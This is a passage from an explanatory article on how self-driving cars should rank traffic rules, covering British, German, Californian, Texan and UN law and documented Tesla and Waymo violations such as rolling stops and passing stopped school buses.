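| To let an emergency vehicle pass | 70 (56%) |
| To avoid a collision | 64 (52%) |
| To keep traffic flowing | 46 (37%) |

Avoiding a collision had less support than making way for an ambulance, perhaps because a car can make way at walking pace but would probably mount the kerb at speed to avoid a collision. A bus industry group proposed a limit of about 5 km/h for making way. Transport Systems Catapult, a British research centre, argued that swerving would very rarely be the best response on a road with a 30 mph limit, and that the car's sensors might miss someone coming out of a building. Some respondents rejected all three reasons for mounting the pavement. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80% of those who answered, thought self-driving cars should never do so.

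The commissions also asked whether a car could exceed the speed limit within the tolerance that police usually allow, 10% plus 2 mph. On a 30 mph road, this means driving at up to 35 mph, which gives a car 36% more kinetic energy than at 30. About 60 of the 123 respondents opposed any speeding, and a similar number would accept it in some circumstances. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a road safety charity, objected that the tolerance exists because speed cameras are imprecise and police concentrate on serious offenders. Transport Systems Catapult expected manufacturers to treat any tolerance as the new limit.

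Motorists were more relaxed. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 of them, and 68% would let a self-driving car exceed the speed limit within the tolerance to keep traffic flowing, while 85% would allow it for safety. Pedestrians, who would bear much of the extra risk, might have answered differently.

The most controversial question was whether a car could "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who didn't move might get hurt. About 60 of 125 respondents were strongly opposed, and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. Charles Fox, who studies how self-driving cars and pedestrians interact, made the strongest case for it. He argued that if people know a car will always give way, they will take priority every time and the car will never get anywhere, so it needs to pose a small but credible threat. But his argument only requires that blocking the car has some unpleasant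 consequence, which needn't be an injury. One consultancy suggested, partly to provoke debate, increasingly loud warnings or a spray of water. The consultancy also distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately touching them, which it thought would hardly ever be acceptable.

The commissions concluded that a digital highway code can't set precise rules for every situation, and that developers can't specify a car's behaviour in every situation either. Instead of listing permitted violations, they suggested a forum where regulators and developers would work out how existing rules apply, for instance when a car may cross a white line, and report to the public. Their model was Singapore, whose 2019 technical reference puts safety first and traffic flow second. One of its examples is crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked car.

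### The careful and competent driver

In a later consultation, the commissions asked how safe a self-driving car should be. The Urban Transport Group quotes the three options in its response: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. The last option could be the easiest to meet, because the average includes people who drive drunk or exhausted.

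The commissions' final report recommended a new law under which the company behind the driving system, not the person in the car, would be responsible for how the car drives, according to TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers*. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Under section 1, a self-driving car must be able to travel "safely and legally", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so the Act doesn't require perfect compliance. Section 2 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make roads safer than they would be without self-driving cars.

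A careful and competent driver would probably pass the double-parked truck once the road was clear, and British law allows this. It is harder to say whether she would drive at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone to keep up with traffic. A driving examiner would say no, but most motorists in the RAC poll might disagree.

The government has to either settle such questions in the Statement of Safety Principles or leave them to the officials who authorise cars. It opened a call for evidence on the statement in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Until a statement is in force, manufacturers have to guess what level of risk counts as "acceptably low".

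### Germany's technical supervisor

German law has the car request a decision from a person. In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in officially approved operating areas. A "technical supervisor" oversees each car remotely. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving" among the law's principles, and the German Federal Government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* explains that the supervisor doesn't steer the car from outside.

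Section 1e lists what the car must be able to do. It must obey traffic law by itself and, as the Library of Congress (2021) summarises, put itself into a "minimal risk state" if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. In this state, the car stands still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. If a solid line leaves no lawful way past the double-parked truck, the procedure works like this:

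1. The car recognises that it can't continue legally, and stops.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor, such as crossing the line and returning after the truck, and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve a proposed manoeuvre. Under section 1f, she must approve it if the data let her assess the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger road safety.
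4. The car carries out the approved manoeuvre itself.

The car can't begin an illegal pass without the supervisor, and it must check any manoeuvre she specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and stay in a minimal risk state.

This closely resembles the planner by Halder and colleagues, which needs approval from an operator or an automatic check before it breaks a rule. The car still needs a ranking to choose which illegal manoeuvres to propose. It also needs violation scores, so that it doesn't propose crossing the line by two metres when 50 cm is enough.

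Sections 1e and 1f tell the supervisor when to approve a manoeuvre, but they neither list the traffic rules she may set aside nor add an exception to the rule about the line. Approval is also slow compared with driving. If 20 cars each met three blocked lanes an hour and each request took a minute, one supervisor would spend the whole hour on requests. If two arrived together, one car would have to wait in traffic. Pressed for time, she might start approving every request.

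No supervisor can respond in time if a child runs into the road. For emergencies, section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. It may not weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age. German law sets the top of the ranking, much as Censi and colleagues recommended, and leaves most of the rest open.

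### California's notices of noncompliance

California leaves the first decision about when a self-driving car may break a road rule to the manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for self-driving cars in public service. Its rules for these cars, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local traffic rules "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or other road users.

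The exception covers safety but doesn't mention traffic flow. It clearly applies to a car that swerves over a line to avoid a cyclist. It applies to a car that crosses the line to pass a double-parked truck only if waiting is more dangerous than crossing, for example because drivers behind it have started to overtake blindly. It doesn't apply if the car crosses just to save its passenger five minutes.

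The rules for heavy self-driving trucks make the same distinction more explicitly. These trucks have to keep to specified routes, and may take an alternative only if they need to keep moving for safety, not for commercial reasons.

The certification concerns how the manufacturer designs the car and doesn't stop the police from recording a violation. Until recently, though, they had no suitable way to do so. Existing citations could go only to a licensed person, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, so officers in San Bruno who saw a robotaxi make an illegal U-turn had nobody to cite.

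Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an alleged traffic violation by a self-driving car may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer must confirm that the automated system was engaged, and record the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate. The manufacturer must send the notice to the California DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. An officer who reasonably believed that the car's driving created a danger or a risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* applies the same procedure to test vehicles.

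The section that creates these notices sets no fine, although news reports call them tickets. Their force comes from the DMV, which can respond by demanding sensor data, video, and the system's braking and steering commands. It can restrict the number of cars, the area, the types of road or the hours of operation, or require a person on board. It can also suspend or revoke the permit, normally with 30 days' written notice. If the department finds an "imminent hazard", it can act immediately. The company may then request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

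The DMV has already used the imminent-hazard ground. On 17 November 2026, it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order followed incidents in which the cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Neither report shows that notices of noncompliance led to the order, which is therefore better evidence of the DMV's power to restrict a company than of the notices' value.

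The notice procedure has no separate category for justified violations. A car that crosses a line to avoid hitting a child can receive the same notice as one that crosses to save time, and may be more likely to get the priority mark because an emergency swerve looks dangerous. The justification can still count, because the officer may decide not to issue a notice and the manufacturer can explain the violation afterwards. Under the state law behind the notices, published as FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer keeps its right to contest the alleged violation.

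A company with a rulebook could support its explanation with the violation scores of the trajectories its planner rejected. But the department would still have to decide whether the company's ranking was acceptable, and the rules contain no standard for that beyond their general wording about safety.

### Texas and the necessity defence

Under the Texas Transportation Code, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator when authorities assess compliance with traffic law, even if the owner isn't in the car. An ordinary citation can therefore be issued to the owner. The code also requires the car to be capable of complying with traffic law, and this requirement doesn't include California's exception for safety. Cities can't add their own rules for self-driving cars. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless service,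 which the state can suspend if their cars endanger the public.

A company charged with a traffic offence might invoke necessity, the defence that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. Section 9.22 of the Texas Penal Code sets three conditions. The person must reasonably believe the act is immediately necessary to avoid imminent harm. By ordinary standards of reasonableness, the need to avoid that harm must clearly outweigh the harm the broken law is meant to prevent. The legislature must not have plainly intended to exclude the defence.

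The second condition is a ranking that a court applies after the event. Suppose a car crosses a solid line into an empty lane to avoid a child. The danger is immediate, and the child's life clearly outweighs a brief crossing of the line, so the defence should succeed. It would probably fail if the car crossed the line to pass the double-parked truck, because a delayed passenger hardly faces imminent harm and the car could wait. But if an ambulance were stuck behind the car, crossing the line to let it through would be much easier to defend.

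California's standard jury instructions also require that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative and did not substantially contribute to the emergency. The defence could therefore fail if a car approached a school too fast to stop, even if swerving was the best option by the time a child appeared. A planner that scores only the next few seconds does not account for whether the car helped cause the emergency.

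It isn't obvious how the defence applies to software, because an engineer who writes the priority has months to think and faces no imminent harm. It seems more sensible to judge whether the car's response to the emergency on the road was reasonable than to conclude that programmed violations never qualify. A human driver can still use the defence even if she decided years ago that she would always swerve for a child.

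Lawyers also distinguish between justification and excuse. An act is justified if it was the right thing to do, and excused if it was wrong but the person doesn't deserve blame, perhaps because she panicked. Software doesn't panic, and its makers had time to consider its priorities, so a company would usually need to show that the violation was justified. That is a higher standard than a frightened human driver may have to meet.

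Courts are good at examining one event in detail, but they give engineers little guidance beforehand. A company might not be able to work out from a ruling about a child on one street what its car should do about a dog on another. A company may also prefer to pay a small fine rather than litigate, in which case no court decides whether the car should have broken the rule.

### The United Nations rule

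United Nations Regulation No. 157 sets approval requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision. Many countries apply it, though the United States doesn't. The regulation requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where the car is driving. It also requires the system to avoid causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. It doesn't specify which of these duties takes priority if they conflict.

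This omission matters less on the roads that the regulation covers than it would in a city. The system may operate only where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates oncoming traffic. A car there can't cross into the opposite lane to pass a truck, so requiring full compliance causes relatively few problems. A rule for city streets would have to deal with far more conflicts. The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum has been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

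### Principles for exceptional driving

Ford's policy is to always follow the law. Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who proposed ranking a car's duties, worked with Ford engineers on whether that policy can apply to self-driving cars. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he argues that the answer is already in the social contract between drivers, which consists of traffic laws and how courts interpret them.

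*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which Gerdes co-wrote, builds on the legal duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. A self-driving car owes this duty to all road users and should normally obey traffic law as well. If somebody else breaches their own duty and creates a conflict, the car may depart from a traffic rule to avoid a collision, but it must still respect its duty of care to everyone else.

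If a cyclist suddenly enters the self-driving car's lane and the oncoming lane is empty, the car can cross the line to avoid her. If swerving would mean hitting an oncoming car, the self-driving car should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, because the oncoming driver did nothing to create the danger. This principle doesn't require the car to compare the value of the two people's lives, so it is far easier to program than most answers to the trolley problem.

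The result resembles the ranking by fault that Censi and colleagues proposed. If the duty of care covers property as well as people, the result has the same weakness, since it could protect an empty parked car rather than a child. The necessity defence would allow the self-driving car to swerve into the parked one, because a dented car is clearly the lesser harm.

The duty of care also doesn't settle what to do about the double-parked truck. Neither passing carefully nor waiting endangers anyone, so a car could meet its duty either way. Whether it may cross the line to save time depends on how much the line rule matters, which someone with authority over that rule has to decide.

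### Strict compliance or delegated judgement

Predictability is one reason to insist on strict compliance. If self-driving cars never mount the pavement, a blind pedestrian can rely on that without guessing how a particular company programmed its cars to weigh her safety. An exception for rare emergencies would weaken this assurance for everyone, including the many people who never encounter one. But strict rules can also make a car less predictable. Other drivers expect it to go round a stopped truck and may not expect it to wait behind one for ten minutes.

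Several respondents to the British consultation raised equal treatment. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety thought it would be wrong to let self-driving cars do something illegal for human drivers. The RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, replied in effect that people already accept a hierarchy of rules for human drivers, who may drive onto an empty pavement to avoid a child. On this view, any sensible exception should apply to everyone, so equal treatment is a reason to rewrite the law for all drivers rather than to hold self-driving cars to a literal reading that police and courts rarely apply to people.

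Self-driving cars still differ from human drivers in scale. A human driver who crosses a line makes one decision. If a company has 3,000 cars and each crosses a line twice a day, its software produces about 2.2 million crossings a year, and a mistake in the condition for crossing would affect all of them. Police discretion works reasonably well for occasional lapses, but it is a poor way to supervise a written policy that a company applies thousands of times a day.

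This is also why democratic control matters. *Driverless Futures*, a British research project, told the commissions that choosing numerical limits can't be "value-free". The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, saw little value in knowing that one brand would mount the pavement to avoid a collision and another wouldn't. If companies choose their own exceptions, pedestrians have no say in them, whereas a legislature at least has to answer to the public.

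The main objection is that legislatures can't foresee enough of the situations that call for an exception. The commissions accepted this when they ruled out a complete digital code. Even the eight British exceptions for solid lines use words such as "necessary", which somebody has to interpret on the road. A car that followed the text strictly would sometimes crash to avoid a harmless violation. Hardly anyone in the debate wants that, although some respondents argued that a well-designed car should avoid such situations.

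The case for letting the car decide is therefore strongest in emergencies, when breaking a rule prevents serious harm and there is no time to ask anyone. It is much weaker when breaking the rule would only save time. A legislature can write exceptions for common, foreseeable situations like the double-parked truck, and until it does, the car can wait or ask a supervisor. Waiting delays the car by minutes, while a wrong decision about a pedestrian can cause harm that can't be undone.

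*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) suggests a way to delegate authority to companies while limiting their discretion. Manufacturers would identify high-risk situations in which the ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary street conditions or people's safety, and demonstrate what their cars do in each. Remote helpers would have defined powers, regulators would know how companies log each approval, and the authority could be withdrawn quickly. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the proposal, but the proposal fits well with rulebooks, which already require engineers to write down their priorities.

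In the truck example, a company might declare that its cars cross a solid line only after waiting 30 seconds behind a stationary vehicle, at no more than 15 km/h, and with a clear view of the oncoming lane throughout. The regulator could test this rule, change the 30-second wait, or reject it. If the logs later showed that cars made such passes safely and often, the legislature could write the exception into law for human drivers too.

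## What cars on the road do

Self-driving cars sometimes break traffic rules on public streets because engineers programmed them to. A neural network may also have copied the violation from human drivers, or the software may have misread the street. Often nobody outside the company knows the cause. Only some violations are evidence of how a company ranks its rules. If a car runs a red light because its software didn't detect the light, that doesn't show that the company ranks anything above stopping for it.

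### Speeding and rolling stops by design

In 2014, Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph (16 km/h) when surrounding traffic was faster. He argued that keeping to the limit in such traffic could be more dangerous. On Wongpiromsarn's 65 mph highway, where most people drive at 80, such a car would do 75. Others would still overtake it, and it would have 33% more kinetic energy than at the limit. If the same margin applied on a street with a 25 mph limit, the increase would be 96%. A fixed margin therefore adds proportionally more energy on slower streets, where people are more likely to be walking. The project later became Waymo, and a statement from 2014 is weak evidence of how Waymo's cars drive now.

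Tesla programmed a violation for stop signs. Its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) steers and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. From October 2020, an early version could roll through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to the recall report that Tesla filed in early 2022, the driver had to have the feature switched on, and the car rolled through only if:

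- the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction
- visibility on the approach was good enough
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that handles vehicle defects, raised the feature with Tesla in January 2022. Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

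The conditions were fairly careful. At 5.6 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about half a metre. But they relied on the software having already detected everyone nearby, and one purpose of a full stop is to give a driver time to look. The software could not distinguish an empty junction from one with a pedestrian whom the cameras had missed. Tesla also had no safety argument like Dolgov's, since stopping fully is seldom risky. In effect, the company had written its own exception to the law, and its cars used it for more than a year before the regulator intervened.

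FSD drivers can now choose between speed profiles. In October 2025, Tesla added "Sloth", which is slower than the existing profiles, and "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than "Hurry". The release notes give no speeds, so readers can't tell how far above the limit each profile goes. The driver remains responsible for obeying the law.

A robotaxi has no driver to take that responsibility. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). NHTSA soon received reports of traffic violations. In September 2026, the agency received a petition alleging that the company's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as the petitioner's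 evidence and estimates the number of cars at 1,000. The agency opened the petition in October to decide whether to grant it, which does not mean it found the allegation true. If the allegation is true, the cause could be a speed setting, a map that lacks the school zone or a sign that the cameras missed.

### Whether keeping up with traffic is safer

The classic evidence for Dolgov's argument is David Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). Solomon compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers involved in crashes with the speeds of ordinary traffic on the same American roads. Drivers slightly above the average speed had the lowest crash rate, and the rate rose for much slower or faster drivers.

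Overtaking is one plausible reason. Suppose the cars in the next lane are 60 m apart and travelling at 80 mph. Each hour, about 400 of them pass a car doing 65 mph, and about 130 pass a car doing 75 mph. Each pass is a chance for somebody to misjudge a lane change.

But the evidence against slow driving is weaker than it looks. Many of the slow cars in crash records were slowing down to turn or had just pulled out, so their low speed was part of a risky manoeuvre. Solomon also relied on estimates of drivers' speeds before they crashed. When later researchers left out turning vehicles, much of the extra risk of driving slowly disappeared.

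Research on city roads suggests the opposite. In *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997), Kloeden, McLean and colleagues compared the reconstructed speeds of 151 cars in injury crashes in Adelaide, Australia, with the speeds of 604 cars that passed the same places without crashing. Where the limit was 60 km/h, the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above it. They found no clear increase in risk for cars below the limit. If this held for a self-driving car, driving 16 km/h over the limit would make an injury crash about nine times as likely.

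It may not hold exactly for self-driving cars, because people who speed may also take other risks, and software can react faster than a person. But a faster car still needs more room to stop and hits harder. A company also has to consider its whole fleet. One car that matches speeding traffic hardly changes the average speed, but thousands would help keep it high. If those cars obeyed the limit instead, they might slow other drivers down.

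On a busy motorway, it is reasonable for a car to avoid a large difference in speed from the traffic around it, though it can often do this legally by moving to the slowest lane. In a city, the evidence favours keeping to the limit. A company with a large fleet could study this by comparing how often its cars have near misses at each speed in similar traffic.

### Parking where it suits the passenger

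Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totaling about $65,000, according to city records reported by the Washington Post. The violations included obstructing traffic, ignoring street-cleaning hours and stopping in prohibited places. Waymo told the newspaper that its cars sometimes stop briefly in a commercial loading zone to let a passenger out if the alternatives are a congested main road or a spot far from the destination.

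That explanation describes a design choice to prefer a short illegal stop over a long walk for the passenger. Some of these stops may be justified, for example if the legal alternative would make someone get out next to fast traffic or if the passenger can't walk far. Blocking a street sweeper is much harder to defend. In Austin, one behavior accounted for 64 of Waymo's 83 parking citations. Random mistakes would be more varied, so the cause was probably either a deliberate setting or one consistent error.

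Fines of $110 each are unlikely to change how a company ranks the rules. Stopping in a loading zone saves the passenger a walk, and it mainly inconveniences the delivery driver who finds the zone occupied. California's exception for safety would not clearly cover such stops.

Waymo has also made its cars less hesitant. In late 2025, one of its product directors told the Wall Street Journal that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" and needed this to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. Assertive driving can be legal, such as taking a gap that a timid driver would let go. Engineers could make a car more assertive by raising a risk threshold, without changing the order of its rules. Outsiders would see the new behaviour but couldn't tell which setting had changed.

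The U-turn that police saw a Waymo car make in San Bruno in September 2025 is harder to classify. The police department called it a glitch, but the officers had seen only what the car did. The map might have lacked the restriction, the cameras might have failed to detect the sign, or the planner might have had data on the restriction and selected the turn anyway to save time. The violation remains unexplained without an account from Waymo of what its software had detected.

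### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by Tesla's FSD on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. In most reports, the car either enters a junction against a red light or moves into an opposing lane.

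Six of the crash reports involve red lights. In at least some incidents, the car stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This pattern looks more like an error than a result of how the software ranks road rules, because a planner that ranked saving time above obeying red lights would be unlikely to stop first and would run lights all over the country. Something about the Joppa junction, such as the position of its signals, may have caused the cars to drive on.

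The reports about opposing lanes cover a wider range of behaviour. Some cars crossed double yellow lines while going straight, and others tried to turn into a road in the wrong direction despite signs. The wrong-way turns are hard to defend, but a car might cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked truck. NHTSA's summary doesn't give a reason for each crossing.

Some of the line crossings could be learned behaviour. Tesla announced in its release notes for version 12 that a neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Human drivers often cross a line to pass an obstacle, so a network that imitates them may do so too. Drivers seldom stop at a red light and then drive through it, so imitation is an unlikely explanation for the incidents in Joppa. When Elon Musk demonstrated an early version in a livestream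 in August 2023, the car started to go through a red light and he had to brake. His remedy was to train the network on more video of similar junctions. Adding videos doesn't give engineers the direct control they would have if they could change one rule in a rulebook and check the effect.

By 3 December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These figures don't give a violation rate, because many drivers never complain and several reports can describe one incident. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles its customers have driven with FSD engaged. It also added railway crossings to the list of possible violations and asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply.

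The investigation was then a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA gathers information before deciding whether to go further. The agency has upgraded a different Tesla investigation to the next stage, an engineering analysis. That investigation concerns how FSD performs in glare and other conditions that impair its cameras, so the upgrade isn't a finding about traffic violations.

### Passing stopped school buses

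The clearest case of a wrong priority came in autumn 2025, when some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, then drove past them. American drivers generally have to stop and wait when a school bus stops with these signals on, because children may be crossing.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September. A car with no safety operator approached the right side of a bus from a side street and stopped. It steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side. Waymo told reporters that the lights and stop sign hadn't been visible from the car's angle, which would make this a perception failure.

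In December, Waymo gave a different explanation for a group of such passings in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software to keep cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and made the car drive on to clear the way. The planner thus gave "don't impede a priority vehicle" precedence over "stay stopped for a school bus".

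The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The trouble began with a release, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Before that, the software presumably seldom treated a waiting car as being in a bus's way, so the two demands rarely conflicted. Engineers can therefore test a ranking thoroughly and still get a bad result after changing a different component.

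The same behaviour could have come from a weighted sum with too much weight on impeding buses, so the recall doesn't prove that Waymo uses a rulebook. Engineers could fix the behaviour by changing the priority or by correcting the violation score. A car waiting beside a school bus with its stop arm out should score zero for impeding it, because the bus isn't trying to move. Waymo told NHTSA that its updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped. Changing the priority also helps when an ambulance is stuck behind the waiting car, but correcting the score for the bus doesn't.

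Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA says Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week, which comes to about 12 million miles between the first known incident and the start of the update. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

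The passings continued after the update. In late November, NHTSA official Topka asked Waymo whether it would take its cars off the road at the usual pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district's letter cited 19 documented passings. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

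In the next documented case, a car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker's mistake, not because of how it ranked the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped correctly, before any other vehicle did. Its software then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

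No ranking can prevent this kind of mistake. If the software treats the bus as having no active signals, the rule about school buses doesn't apply, and driving on has a violation score of zero. A better safeguard would consider how much harm each wrong answer could do. A wrong "yes" keeps the car waiting for perhaps a minute, while a wrong "no" sends it past children who may be about to cross. Engineers could therefore have the car stay stopped whenever its own sensors detect flashing lights, or require a second person to confirm a "no".

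Human drivers also passed the bus that morning. The NTSB describes the other five vehicles that went by as ordinary passenger vehicles, and four of them passed before the Waymo car moved. A network trained on recordings of that street could easily learn that passing a stopped school bus is normal.

The NTSB later began investigating another passing in Austin, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to check whether the recall had worked. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the update. This doesn't prove that the update failed to correct the priority. The later passings may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January did, and school districts were watching more closely by then. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour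 around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reports.

According to NHTSA's notice for another Waymo recall in 2026, the company's cars may enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect when a car is in such a zone. The need for better detection suggests that the cars failed to recognise the closure, rather than recognising it and giving it too low a priority.

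### Waiting for an answer at dark traffic lights

Excessive caution can block a road too. In November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped one of Google's small prototypes for driving 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped these cars at 25 mph for safety. A much larger example came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city.

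Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers in California must. But a car sometimes also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it's safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of a power outage. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars standing in streets that were already congested. Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over. The company doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so we can't tell from the 7,000 crossings how often the arrangement failed.

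Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 40 a minute. If 35 requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 60 arrive each minute for half an hour, 600 requests pile up, and a car at the back of the queue waits 15 minutes. A company that sets its staffing by an average day will have too few workers during a power cut, when many cars send requests at the same time.

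Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, since a car at the back can't move until the one in front does. This is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

Waymo has responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. If a car has data showing that the whole district has lost power, it doesn't need a person to confirm this at every junction. The people who answer the requests can then concentrate on unusual cases, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

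The outage and the school-bus case show that asking a person before acting can fail because the answer may be late or wrong. Asking works best when requests rarely arrive at the same time and the person can see something the software can't. Waymo's questions in these cases were about the facts or whether it was safe to go, and neither the worker nor the software was choosing whether to break a traffic rule. Approving an illegal manoeuvre, as Germany's technical supervisor does, probably takes longer.

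Engineers also have to decide what a car does when no remote worker answers its request for help. Next to a school bus, it should stay where it is. In the middle of a dark junction, it may block an ambulance, so it would be better to clear the junction and pull over. A company that relies on remote workers therefore still needs a ranking of road rules for when they can't respond.

### What companies disclose

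People at Aptiv and Motional have published example rulebooks, but neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes a full ranking of the rules its cars follow. Most public information comes from interviews and recall reports. These cover single conflicts, such as whether to wait for a school bus or clear the way, but not how either rule ranks against the others.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria the software and the remote workers use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also requested video of each incident, the car's planned paths, the predicted movements of other road users and a brief explanation of the car's decision. It didn't specifically request the trajectories that the planner rejected. Investigators would need those trajectories and their scores to see how the car's choice compared with the alternatives.

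Even when a company answers, the public may not learn much. NHTSA lets companies request confidential treatment for business information and file a redacted copy for the public. In the public copy of a reply from Waymo about school zones, the answer on how it determines the speed limit there is blank. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their software from competitors, but a list of which rules come first would reveal far less than the code.

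Cars can break a rule in the same way for different reasons, so a car's behaviour alone doesn't show how its software ranks the rules. Suppose a robotaxi crosses a solid line to pass a double-parked truck. Its planner may rank progress above obeying the line, or it may use a weighted sum in which a long predicted wait outweighed the violation. The company may have programmed a legal exception, or a remote worker may have approved the manoeuvre. The cameras may also have missed the line.

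The car's internal records could rule out some explanations for the crossing. If the software never detected the line, the crossing was an error of perception. If it detected the line and gave the crossing a positive violation score, the planner chose the path despite the violation. A score of zero would suggest an exception or a mistake in the rule. A network that turns camera images directly into steering may have no such score, so investigators would have to test how its behaviour changes when they alter the scene.

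Public records also capture some violations more reliably than others. Investigators could reconstruct what happened in Austin on 12 January because the school bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Cyclists seldom have equipment that measures how closely a car passes them. A company whose cars routinely left cyclists too little room could therefore have a cleaner public record than one whose cars occasionally passed a school bus.
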